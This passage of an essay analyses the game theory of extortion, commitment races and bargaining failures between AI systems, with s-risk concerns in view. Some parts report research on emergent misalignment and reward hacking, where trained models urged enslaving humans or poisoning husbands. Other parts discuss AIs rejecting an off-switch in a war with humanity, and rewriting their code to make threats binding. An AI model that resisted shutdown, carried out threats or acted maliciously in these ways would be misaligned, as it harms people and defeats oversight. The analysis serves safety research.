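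Gauthier makes an exception for general policies. Suppose Alice threatens ten people, of whom eight pay and two refuse. If she presses the button each time someone refuses, she gains $8,000 from the payments and loses $1,000 in total from the two presses. Each press leaves her worse off than backing down would, but she is still $7,000 better off than if she had never made any threats. On Gauthier's new account, pressing can therefore be rational.

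Parfit's objection still applies. Alice has already collected the money, and pressing the button doesn't help her keep it. If pressing it would make future targets more likely to pay, she has an ordinary reason to press and doesn't need Gauthier's theory. Otherwise, it is hard to see why her past profits should give her a reason to press.

Gauthier also says that no rational person can sincerely make an apocalyptic threat, meaning one that would bring disaster on the threatener if carried out, because they would lose more by carrying it out than the whole policy could ever gain them. But if Alice could cause vast suffering for $500, her threat wouldn't be apocalyptic in this sense, so Gauthier's limit wouldn't protect her victims.

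At the end of the article he suggests that threats might be pointless if everyone were fully rational, because the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats. Whether that policy is rational depends partly on what counts as a rational decision.

### Three theories of how to decide

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. A causal decision theorist chooses the act that will cause the best results, and treats other people's past predictions as fixed. An evidential decision theorist chooses the act that would lead her to expect the best results, including what it suggests about things she can't affect. An updateless decision theorist follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before he learned what situation he was in.

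Suppose Alice has shown Bob a timer that will certainly press the button unless he pays. If Bob is a causal decision theorist, he pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $10,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that if Alice is a causal decision theorist and has no timer, Bob can ignore her, because she won't press the button once he has refused. She would still want to buy a timer if she thought it would make him pay.

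According to the same essay, evidential reasoning can favour refusal when refusing makes the threatener less likely to make the threat. This works best while Bob doesn't yet know whether Alice will threaten him. Once he has seen the timer, refusing can't be evidence that she never set it. He would then refuse only if he thought his choice was evidence about something else, such as how other targets would respond or whether he would face more threats later.

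An updateless Bob might refuse to pay even while looking at the timer. If Alice would have set it only because she expected him to pay, his best policy was to refuse. He may deliberately ignore evidence that makes her threat more credible, since responding to such evidence would give her a reason to produce it.

Updateless reasoning may also lead Alice to carry out failed threats. If a policy of threatening and pressing was worth $700 in advance, she has much the same reason to follow through as in Gauthier's 1984 argument. But she could imagine choosing a policy before knowing whether she would be the threatener or the target. Payments from Bob to Alice would then cancel out, while every press of the button would destroy $10,500. If one target in five refused, each threat would cost the two of them $2,100 on average, so she would prefer a policy of never making threats. This argument depends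 on Alice believing that other agents reason much as she does. It also requires her to ignore that she is the one with the button, and a very powerful AI system might see no reason to do so.

### The case for never yielding

The main argument for refusing every threat is that a threatener who expects a refusal has nothing to gain. If Alice can predict Bob's answer, she won't threaten him when she expects him to refuse. Bob loses nothing by this policy as long as her predictions are right.

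Suppose Alice threatens Bob only when she predicts that he will pay, and always presses the button if he refuses. Her predictions are wrong 5% of the time. If Bob's policy is to pay, he faces a demand for $1,000 95% of the time and loses $950 on average. If his policy is to refuse, he faces a threat only 5% of the time, but each one costs him $10,000, so he loses $500 on average. Refusing is better for him as long as she is wrong less than one time in eleven.

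If Alice threatened something that Bob considered as bad as losing $100,000, refusing would be the better policy only if she was wrong less than about 1% of the time. So the policy needs a much more accurate threatener when the threatened harm is extreme. (If Alice knew that almost everyone refused, she should learn to distrust her own predictions that someone will pay, which would help Bob.)

Refusing also changes who bears the risk. If Bob always pays, Alice collects a lot of money but never carries out a threat, whereas if he always refuses, she makes far fewer threats but carries out every one. If the victims are animals or digital minds, and Bob's own losses understate how much their suffering matters, the policy that is best for him could be worse for them. But if targets usually paid, that would attract more threateners, some of whom would eventually meet a target who couldn't or wouldn't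 pay.

### What if they can read each other's code?

A footnote to *Research priorities for preventing threats* explains why nobody would carry out a threat if threateners could perfectly predict how targets would respond. A threatener who foresees that the target will yield doesn't need to carry out the threat, and one who foresees a refusal doesn't make it. The target might still yield, so perfect prediction wouldn't remove the whole problem.

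Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other. Bob can refuse every threat, or pay whenever he sees that Alice will press the button if he refuses. Alice can read Bob's program first and threaten him only if he will pay, or she can threaten him without reading it. Either way, she presses the button if he refuses. The table shows how much money each ends up with.

| | Bob refuses every threat | Bob pays if the threat is real |
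|---|---|---|
| Alice looks before threatening | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| Alice threatens without looking | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |

If Alice and Bob each play a single fixed policy, the game has two equilibria. In one, Alice reads Bob's code before deciding whether to threaten, and Bob's policy is to refuse, so she makes no threat. In the other, Alice threatens without reading his code, and Bob gives in. In both cases, neither can do better by changing only their own policy, and they can't determine which equilibrium they are in just by being able to read code.

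A reader's comment on *Research priorities for preventing threats* points out that either party could choose not to look at what the other has committed to. Alice could say that she will threaten Bob whether or not he has committed to refusing, and that he can believe her because she won't check. Bob could likewise commit to refusing without reading her program. If they both do this, Alice presses the button, Bob is ruined and Alice loses $500.

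Once Bob's policy is fixed, Alice never does better by not looking. She may still choose not to look, hoping he will notice and adapt, which can lead to a race to commit first. If Bob faces a mixture of Alices, he should refuse as long as the share who threaten without looking is below his critical risk of one in ten. If they threaten a harm ten times worse, refusing is no better for him than paying when just one in a hundred threatens without looking.

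Simulating an opponent protects against bluffs, but it can also make new threats possible, because a threatener can prove that she isn't bluffing. If Bob couldn't read Alice's program, he might reasonably assume that she would rather keep her $500 than press the button, and she would have little reason to threaten him. Once he can run the program and see that it presses the button after a refusal, her threat is credible.

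### Yielding some of the time

Bob doesn't have to choose between always paying and never paying. He could pay with a probability low enough that Alice doesn't profit from threatening him. If he pays with probability p and she always presses after a refusal, her average gain is:

$1,000 × p − $500 × (1 − p)

This is zero when p is one third. If Bob pays slightly less often than that, Alice loses money on average by threatening him, so she won't threaten him if she knows his policy and cares only about money. In general, the break-even value of p is her cost of carrying out the threat divided by the sum of that cost and the demand.

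Paying one time in three is better than never paying when Alice makes the threat anyway, perhaps because she has misjudged Bob. He then loses $7,000 on average instead of $10,000, and Alice presses the button a third less often.

| Alice's demand | Her cost of pressing | Bob must pay less often than |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $500 | 83% |
| $1,000 | $500 | 33% |
| $4,750 | $500 | 9.5% |
| $1,000 | $50 | 4.8% |

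Bob can give in to small demands most of the time and still deter Alice from making threats. But if carrying out the threat would leave her only slightly worse off, he has to refuse almost always. If it would leave her no worse off, any chance that he gives in makes the threat worth trying. If she would enjoy carrying it out, even certain refusal won't deter her.

The limit doesn't depend on how much harm Alice threatens. For a $1,000 demand, Bob would have to refuse about two thirds of the time whether she threatened to destroy his savings or to torture a million people, provided that carrying out either threat would cost her $500. But if the policy failed to deter her, carrying out the second threat would do vastly more harm.

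Alice can also weaken the policy by threatening only a chance of harm. Suppose she commits to an 11% chance of pressing after a refusal, just above Bob's critical risk of 10%. A refusal then costs her only $55 on average, so the threat is unprofitable only if Bob pays less than about 5% of the time.

Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice's costs are, and she has a reason to understate them. Alice has to believe that he will follow his random draw. If he draws a refusal and the threat is real, he will want to pay instead, so he faces the same commitment problem as a threatener whose bluff has been called.

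### Unfair offers

The same method works for bargaining over something that neither side owns yet. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a version of it in his fiction. Suppose Alice and Bob have earned 10 units together by doing equal work. Alice proposes how to divide them, and if Bob rejects her proposal, neither gets anything. She offers him 4 units and keeps 6. If he accepted with a probability of five sixths, she would get 5 units on average, the same as from an equal split that he was sure to accept. So he accepts slightly less often, and she gets less on average than if she had offered an equal split.

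This is less strict than rejecting every offer below half. If Alice honestly believes that 5.5 units is her fair share, Bob can still accept about 90% of the time, so a small disagreement about fairness usually ends in a deal. A demand for 9 units would fail nearly half the time.

The same rule applies to extortion. If the fair result is that both keep their $10,000, Bob should make sure that threatening him gets Alice no more than $10,000 on average. A bargaining rule with this property is threat-resistant, meaning that nobody profits from acquiring a way to hurt both themselves and others. Nash's model isn't threat-resistant, because Alice's button earns her $4,750. In this case, replacing the disagreement point that her threat creates with the default outcome would make it threat-resistant. If she and Bob could also make $2,000 by working together, they would then each get $1,000 of it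 whether or not she had a button.

It is hard to decide which harms a policy of refusing threats should not cover. Suppose Alice wants to build a noisy factory that would earn her $500 and cost Bob $10,000. She would build it even if Bob could never pay her to stop, so paying her $600 not to build it would be an ordinary trade. A rule against all such payments would leave both of them worse off.

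But if Bob pays people who would have hurt him anyway, Alice has a reason to become one of them. She could change her preferences so that she enjoys pressing the button, then tell him truthfully that she isn't making a threat. Bob could refuse to pay anyone who changed their preferences to get paid, but he would have to know why Alice changed hers, which may be much harder to find out than what she wants now.

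### What if they disagree about what is fair?

These policies work best when both sides agree on what is fair, or at least on what counts as a threat, but neither is easy to define. If Bob announces that he will reject any offer below half, he is promising to hurt himself and Alice unless she does what he wants, which is a threat by the usual game-theoretic definition. One would need a standard of fairness to argue that his rule differs from extortion because it still allows an agreement that is good for both, while extortion aims to get more than fair cooperation would give.

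Suppose Alice and Bob each sincerely think they deserve 6 of the 10 units. Alice proposes to keep 6, but Bob thinks her fair share is 4. Under Yudkowsky's method, he accepts at most two thirds of the time, so they fail to agree at least one time in three. If each thought they deserved 9, they would fail about eight times in nine. These failures happen even though neither is trying to extort the other. They may be tolerable if Alice and Bob lose only the 10 units, but in a serious conflict, failing to agree could mean that somebody carries out a threat. Real opponents can disagree this much about the default, as the Americans and Soviets did over missiles in Cuba.

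Defenders of probabilistic refusal can reply that it doesn't require exact agreement. Small disagreements cause only a small risk of failure, and each side has a reason to moderate its demands if it knows how the other will respond. In a 2026 discussion of DiGiovanni's research agenda, one critic went further and said that smart agents using logical decision theories, a family that includes updateless decision theory, should solve the problem without much help. The critic pointed to policies of giving in to threats just rarely enough that nobody has an incentive to make them.

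DiGiovanni replied that it is irrational to threaten someone known to follow such a policy, but a threatener may have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy. For example, suppose Alice believes 40% of targets will pay. She expects to gain $100 on average from each threat, so she sets her timers. One of her targets, Bob, pays less than a third of the time. She wouldn't have threatened him if she had known this, but she can no longer stop the timer.

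A policy of refusing every threat has a serious limitation. It can remove the incentive to make threats only for threateners who learn about the policy and believe it before they commit to carrying out their threats.

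## Why would threats be carried out if both sides lose by it?

If Bob refuses and Alice presses the button, she loses $500 and he loses $10,000. Both would have been better off if he had paid, or if she had never threatened him. Wars raise the same puzzle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two governments that know a war will harm them both don't settle beforehand.

In his example, two sides can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if one side would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂ (as shares of the prize), both prefer peace whenever the first side's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂. The width of this range is c₁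 + c₂, so the most destructive conflicts should be the easiest to settle.

A settlement could give each side what it expects to win by fighting and spare it the losses of a fight. So expecting to gain more than they would lose doesn't explain why the two sides fight. This assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide whatever is in dispute or compensate each other for it.

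Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who start wars whose harms fall on other people. The second group matters a lot for s-risks, because the victims' suffering gives the parties a reason to settle only to the extent that they care about it, as with the hostage in the kidnapping example.

### A list of causes

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, extends Fearon's answer to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems with broadly human abilities. Clifton asks how agents that each maximise their own expected utility could end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some available alternative. The main causes on the list are:

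- private information that the parties can't or won't disclose
- an inability to commit to a peaceful settlement
- miscoordination, especially through incompatible commitments

Clifton also lists three less likely causes. The parties may be unable to divide the prize or draw lots for it, they may settle into a bad equilibrium although a better one exists, or one of them may fear that the other will punish cooperation.

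Clifton argues informally that the list is complete, apart from a few implausible edge cases. Suppose the parties know each other's payoffs. If they can also make conditional commitments and randomise together, they always have an equilibrium that wastes nothing, by Kalai and colleagues' theorem about commitment devices. So if they have only wasteful equilibria, they must lack one of those abilities. If they don't know each other's payoffs, private information may be the cause of the waste. If a good equilibrium exists and they fight anyway, either they have settled on a bad one or at least one of them has misjudged the other's strategy.

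This argument is sound, but mostly because the categories cover every possibility by definition. The boundaries between them are less certain. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes cause many wars, since states can usually pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. For example, two countries could toss a coin for a holy site, but the loser might then fight for it anyway. The list would still be complete if indivisible prizes were counted as commitment problems.

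The more important limits come from Clifton's definitions. The list assumes rational agents, so it leaves out mistakes. It also leaves out agents who don't mind conflict, because conflict isn't wasteful by their standards. And we can't use it to predict which disputes will turn violent. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

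### When the threatener can't tell who will pay

Suppose 80% of targets would pay Alice $1,000 rather than lose everything, and the other 20% would rather be ruined than pay. Alice can't tell them apart. A binding threat is profitable on average if more than a third of targets would give in, so she threatens everyone and has to carry out the threat against the 20% who refuse.

Neither Alice nor her targets made a mistake. She knew that some threats would fail, and the targets who refused preferred the consequences to giving in. But if she had known who would refuse, she would not have threatened them, and both sides would have been better off.

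Alice may take such risks even if a safe threat is available. Suppose every target would pay $1,000, and half of them would pay as much as $4,000. A demand for $1,000 always succeeds, while a demand for $4,000 succeeds half the time and gains her $1,750 on average, after subtracting the cost of carrying out the threats that fail. She therefore makes the larger demand and ends up pressing the button about half the time. Fearon proves a similar result for states. If a state doesn't know how costly its opponent would find a war, and its own costs aren't too high, its best demand carries some risk of war.

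The sides may also disagree about who would win. If both sides in Fearon's example felt certain of victory, each would hold out for at least $80 of the $100. Fearon points out that two fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces than the Russians had about Japanese forces.

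Telling the truth doesn't solve the problem, because a bluffer would say the same thing. If Alice spared any target who said he would refuse, they would all say so, and she would learn nothing. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect because the Germans had already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Japan had another reason to stay silent in 1904, since explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

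A side can make its threats believable by taking a step that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops, but that step can itself make war more likely. Some sides even fight to show how strong or determined they are, and Fearon suggests that this is why small nations sometimes fight losing wars against large ones.

### Why not let the other side look?

AI systems might be able to prove things about themselves that people can only assert. If they could, the most determined targets would prove to Alice that they would never pay. She would then assume that the targets who stayed silent were less determined, which would give the most determined of them a reason to disclose too. This could continue until Alice could learn as much from a target's silence as from disclosure. Economists call this unravelling, and when it works, the possibility of proof is enough to remove private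 information.

A side can't always avoid conflict by proving how strong or determined it is. Clifton suggests that resource-intensive simulations might be the only way to find out how willing a very complex civilisation is to fight. Proof can also reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a strong army that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see its strength. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. As long as the other country has to guess, it won't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out. Its opponent thinks the country is probably weak and demands too much, and they go to war.

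Their solution is conditional disclosure. Each side uses a program that reveals its secrets only to a program that will reveal its own and stick to an agreed outcome. The country with the weak point can then admit the inspectors, because their government has already bound itself not to attack. If a program fails to meet the conditions, the other side reveals nothing to it and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that every efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect under such punishment can then be an equilibrium. (An outcome is efficient if no change could make one side better off without making another worse off.)

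The two sides might do this by placing copies of themselves in a secure box where the copies could read each other's code. The copies would report only what both sides had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if either copy tried to send out anything more. But each side would still have to show that the code in the box was the code that really governed it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an idealised standard, which no human institution or AI system can yet meet. Like the earlier theorems about commitment devices, theirs allows extortionate equilibria and doesn't show which equilibrium the parties will reach. If the two sides aim for different equilibria, they may still end up in conflict.

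### When neither side can promise peace

Two sides may understand each other perfectly and still fight because neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely rely on a promise of peace, and the threat of retaliation doesn't help because a dead victim can't retaliate.

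A large enough advantage from striking first can leave no agreement that both sides prefer to attacking. Suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning the $100 from 50% to 75%. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side after its $20 cost, and no split can give both of them that much. If striking first raised the chance only to 65%, an attack would be worth $45, and both sides would still prefer a roughly equal split. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every agreement. European leaders in 1914 believed that the advantages were large, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks such advantages more often make war more likely by leaving less room for agreement.

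Shifts in power cause a similar problem, which Fearon considers more common. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 to share this year and another $100 next year. Bob would win a war 80% of the time this year but only 20% of the time next year. A war costs each side $20, and the winner takes all the money from then on. Attacking now is worth $140 to Bob on average. If he waits, Alice can keep all of next year's money, because fighting her for it would gain him nothing on average. Even if she gives him the whole $100 this year, he does better by attacking now.

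War would leave Alice with only $20 on average. If she could bind herself to give Bob $50 next year as well as all of this year's money, he would get $150 and she would get $50, and both would prefer that to fighting. Bob attacks because he expects bad peace terms once Alice is stronger, not because he thinks she will attack him later.

Extortion faces the same problem, because a target who expects further demands has less reason to meet the first.

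Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies these ideas to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and different goals. He thinks private information and shifting power would both be worse problems than they usually are between states. Scores on multiple-choice tests are little help in predicting who would win a war, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Humans might also assume they would certainly win. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, humans certain of victory would hold out for at least 80%, while AI systems that thought the odds were even would hold out for at least 40%, so no division could satisfy both.

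AI capabilities could also grow quickly and in sudden jumps, which would give humans a reason to attack early and AI systems a reason to attack before humans do. Some possible compromises would themselves shift the balance of power. AI systems that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who let AI systems improve themselves. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which would reduce the shift in power that both sides fear.

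He also expects such a war to be hard to limit. Human armies often show restraint because each side has civilians and cities that it wants the other to spare. AI systems might have neither, and their data centres might stand inside human cities. The difficulty of limiting the war matters more for s-risks than its outbreak, because without shared limits there would be less to stop either side from using suffering as a weapon.

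Goldstein gives reasons why the risk would be higher than in a war between states, but does not estimate how high. His argument also requires AI systems to act together against humanity, which he thinks they could do even without a government of their own.

### Two demands that don't fit together

Even if Alice and Bob can make binding commitments and know each other's payoffs, they can still clash if they commit to incompatible demands. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and each must commit to demanding 60 or 40 before learning the other's demand. If both demand 60, they carry out threats against each other and each loses D.

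| | Bob demands 60 | Bob demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice demands 60 | Each loses D | Alice 60, Bob 40 |
| Alice demands 40 | Alice 40, Bob 60 | Each gets 40, and 20 goes unclaimed |

If Alice demands 40, she gets 40 whatever Bob does. If she demands 60 and thinks there is a probability q that Bob will too, she expects to get:

60 × (1 − q) − D × q

This is more than 40 if q is less than 20/(60 + D). When D is 40, she should demand 60 if she thinks Bob is less than 20% likely to do the same. When D is 940, she should demand 60 only if she thinks he is less than 2% likely to.

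A higher D makes both sides more cautious, but it can also make a small error disastrous. Suppose D is 940 and each side thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will demand 60. Demanding 60 is then worth 50 on average, so both do it, and each loses 940. If they had put the chance at 3%, both would have demanded 40. Few people could confidently tell a 1% chance that a stranger will make a tough demand from a 3% chance, especially in a new situation.

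Clifton adds miscoordination to Fearon's causes of war. Fearon found it far-fetched that two states would go to war merely because they had failed to coordinate, but he was discussing a case in which both sides want the same outcome and only need to reassure each other. Alice and Bob want different outcomes, so if they talk beforehand, each has a reason to insist on 60.

### Commitment races

If Bob finds out that Alice has already committed to 60, his best response is to demand 40. So each wants to commit first and make sure the other knows it. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could push powerful AI systems to make commitments before they have thought them through.

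Kokotajlo calls agents both bullies and cowards if they consider only the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how they came to face their choices. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. Who counts as first depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time.

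In his main example, two AGIs think for a while about game theory, then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. But they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. Years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

Two standards of fairness can give quite different answers. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide, but Bob can use at most 50. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains, gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so Alice gets about 67 and Bob about 33. If Alice has committed to the second standard and Bob to the first, each will see as bullying a demand that the other considers fair.

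One objection is that advanced AI systems would be too intelligent to make such commitments. Kokotajlo answers that they gain by committing before others do, so they may commit before they are wise enough to see the danger. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats today. He replies that an AI could bind itself by changing its code, while a human usually can't. His example is a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

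As with threats, agents would have less reason to race to make commitments if they expected others to ignore the ones meant to exploit them. So the danger depends on the way early AI systems reason about each other. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

### What equilibrium leaves out

Game theorists usually look for the equilibria of a game like the one above. Two of them are peaceful, with one side demanding 60 and the other 40. In a third, each side demands 60 with probability 20/(60 + D), which leaves the other indifferent between its two demands. Raising D from 40 to 940 reduces the frequency of clashes in this equilibrium from 4% to 0.04%, and the average loss from clashes falls by more than three quarters.

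This result, which makes very destructive threats look rather safe, depends on both sides knowing each other's strategies. Suppose instead that each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the other is sure to give way, and otherwise demands 40. They then clash 1 time in 100. When D is 940, each loses 9.4 on average, which is 25 times as much as in equilibrium.

*Taboo "equilibrium"* (DiGiovanni, 2026) criticises the habit of assuming equilibrium in research on AI bargaining. Agents might make mistakes, and they may also have a reason not to find out what the other side has committed to.

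Alice and Bob could still make incompatible demands even if Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own. Looking would let him make a compatible demand, but Alice can foresee that someone who looks first will probably adapt to what he sees. She can therefore write a program that demands 60 if Bob has looked and perhaps less if he hasn't. Looking then gets Bob 40 for certain. If he thinks she is unlikely enough to demand 60 from someone who hasn't looked, he does better not to look and to demand 60 himself.

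Bob could instead commit without looking, but have his program lower its demand if the two demands turn out to be incompatible. But Alice can demand more from any program that backs down this way.

The two sides might also avoid conflict because they reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as a guide to the other's. DiGiovanni doubts we can count on this. Two agents can share a decision theory and still model the situation differently or notice different evidence.

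DiGiovanni argues that rational agents may not learn to predict each other from past behaviour, as a defender of equilibrium might expect them to. They may have little relevant experience, since earlier encounters probably had lower stakes, and the other agent may have changed its views since then. Humans often depart from equilibrium even in simple games. DiGiovanni proposes asking what each agent would plausibly believe about the other, and what it would then do, instead of assuming equilibrium.

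This makes the theorem on conditional disclosure less reassuring than it seems. A peaceful equilibrium may be available, but the parties may have chosen not to learn what they need to know to reach it. DiGiovanni doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is always rational, and the argument doesn't include an estimate of how often agents would clash.

### Spite and unforgivingness

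The discussion so far has assumed that both sides dislike conflict, but some agents may mind it less or even want it. Clifton calls such agents' preferences "conflict-prone" and describes two extremes. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its only aim were to make another agent worse off. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. If two unforgiving agents want different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

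Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions make conflict more likely because they rule out some settlements. In Fearon's example, both sides prefer any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70 to fighting. The table shows what happens if each side also dislikes the other having money.

| How much each side minds the other having $1 | Shares that both prefer to fighting |
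|---|---|
| Not at all | $30 to $70 |
| As much as losing 25 cents | $38 to $62 |
| As much as losing 50 cents | About $43 to $57 |
| As much as losing $1 | None |

Even slight spite can make severe threats easier to carry out. Pressing the button costs Alice $500 and Bob $10,000. If she values each dollar he loses at 3 cents, his loss is worth $300 to her, which reduces her net cost to $200. She then breaks even if about one target in six pays, instead of one in three. At 5 cents, her net cost is zero, and she no longer needs a timer or a bet to be believed. The more harm the button does, the less spite is needed to offset her cost. If it cost Bob $100,000, half a cent per dollar would be enough.

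### Where could spite come from?

Clifton cites several evolutionary models in which natural selection can favour spite, meaning harming oneself to harm another, because success depends on doing better than one's competitors. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to lower a rival's score by 3. If they are the only competitors, the agent gains 2 points relative to its rival. If the agent has 100 rivals and harms one of them, their average score falls by only 0.03, so the agent loses ground overall. Spite is therefore most advantageous when there are few competitors.

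AI training could have a similar effect. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, they may favour agents that give up some of their own score to lower someone else's. Clifton suggests identifying training environments that do this and removing them where that wouldn't make the agents less competitive. Unforgiving agents could also survive selection. Clifton cites a bargaining model by Abreu and Sethi in which a minority of them persists because more flexible reasoning carries a penalty.

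An AI could also learn spite by misunderstanding people. Negotiators often wrongly assume that whatever is good for the other side is bad for their own. An AI that learned from their behaviour might conclude that negotiators want the other side to lose. People may also feel real spite towards AI systems. Goldstein notes that people sometimes take pleasure in the suffering of outsiders, and expects many to see AI systems as outsiders.

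These are arguments about what training might do, but there is also some evidence about malicious traits in today's language models. According to the abstracts in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* listing, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. Misaligned answers accounted for up to 50% of responses in some cases. The effect didn't appear when the training examples included the explanation that the code was for a computer security class.

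Training data that looks harmless can also have this effect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues trained models to exploit flaws in how harmless tasks, such as writing poems, were graded. One of the models then encouraged users to poison their husbands. A separate experiment trained a model only on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and about 16% of its answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned.

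These results show that malicious behaviour can appear without anyone intending it. They don't show that the models are spiteful in the sense that matters here, because a model gives up nothing by writing something cruel. A better test would be whether a model in a negotiation accepts a loss to hurt its opponent when it gains nothing by doing so. Developers can already reduce some of these effects with inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction that asks for the bad trait during training, then remove it when people use the model. The model learns less of the trait because the instruction already accounts for it. But the technique can leave a backdoor, so that similar instructions still bring out the trait.

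### Mistakes and false alarms

Real parties also make mistakes, which Fearon and Clifton exclude to explain conflict between rational agents. Military analysts with the same evidence can reach different conclusions because war is complicated, and leaders may believe their own propaganda. Goldstein adds that AI systems might make decisions so fast that humans would have to hurry too, which leads to more errors.

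A party that has promised to retaliate must also recognise an attack. Suppose Bob has a device that retaliates automatically. In a year it examines 1,000 events, of which one is a real attack. It catches the attack and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless events, so it retaliates about ten times against people who did nothing and once against an attacker. The figures are invented, but any detector has this problem if attacks are rare enough. If nobody can stop the device, as with Kahn's doomsday machine, every false alarm does real harm.

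Extortion threats can also be carried out by mistake. If Alice's timer fails to register Bob's payment, it ruins him even though he did what she wanted. A target with a policy of refusing threats can also wrongly reject a warning or a hard but honest offer that it mistakes for a threat. In Kokotajlo's example, the two AGIs define bullying differently, which has much the same effect as a faulty sensor.

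### Would better commitment and transparency help?

With perfect commitment and transparency, Alice could see who would refuse, and rising powers could bind themselves to keep today's agreements. Private information and the inability to promise peace would then stop being obstacles, at least in the sense that a peaceful equilibrium would exist. The parties could still make incompatible demands, because each may have to commit before it knows what the other will do. Greater power to commit could make this worse, since sides that can't bind themselves can back down. A spiteful agent would still be spiteful, and transparency could show it what its opponent fears most.

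A partial improvement may do more harm than good, even when a perfect one would solve the problem. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage threateners to take more risks, and reports that some internal models at the Center on Long-Term Risk support this. The table uses Alice's numbers to illustrate how this could happen. It assumes that she demands $1,000, that she threatens only when she expects a profit, and that each target's answer is fixed in advance.

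| What Alice can do | Threats she carries out per 100 targets if 80 would pay | If 25 would pay |
|---|---|---|
| She can't commit | 0 | 0 |
| She can commit but can't tell who would pay | 20 | 0 |
| She can commit and judges each target correctly 90% of the time | 2 | 7.5 |
| She can commit and judges every target correctly | 0 | 0 |

If 80 targets would pay, targets fare worst when Alice can commit to her threats but can't tell who would pay. If only 25 would pay, threatening everyone would lose her money, so she threatens nobody. A fairly accurate test makes it profitable for her to threaten the targets it picks out, and she presses the button whenever one of them refuses. Better information then leads to harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Targets could respond by changing their policies, which the table leaves out.

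AI systems may spend a long time in these intermediate stages. Clifton points out that building a more transparent successor could be slow and difficult, and an AI that stopped to do it might fall behind its rivals. AIs could also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect an opponent or design a trustworthy successor. Early AGIs might then be able to do far more damage than any human negotiator while being little better at reaching a settlement.

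## What do past conflicts and experiments with AI models show about the danger?

Game theory can explain how a threat might fail and be carried out anyway, but not how often this happens. Nobody has threatened suffering on the scale of an s-risk, so the evidence comes from smaller threats by governments and criminals, and from tests of AI models in made-up situations.

### Threats between states

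*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. It leaves out deterrent threats, threats made during a war, and threats against rebels or terrorists. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41%. Threats to defend another country may work somewhat more often, since two earlier studies found success rates of 59% and 50%. Sechser warns that governments make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

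Stronger states did worse than weaker ones.

| State making the threat | Number of threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

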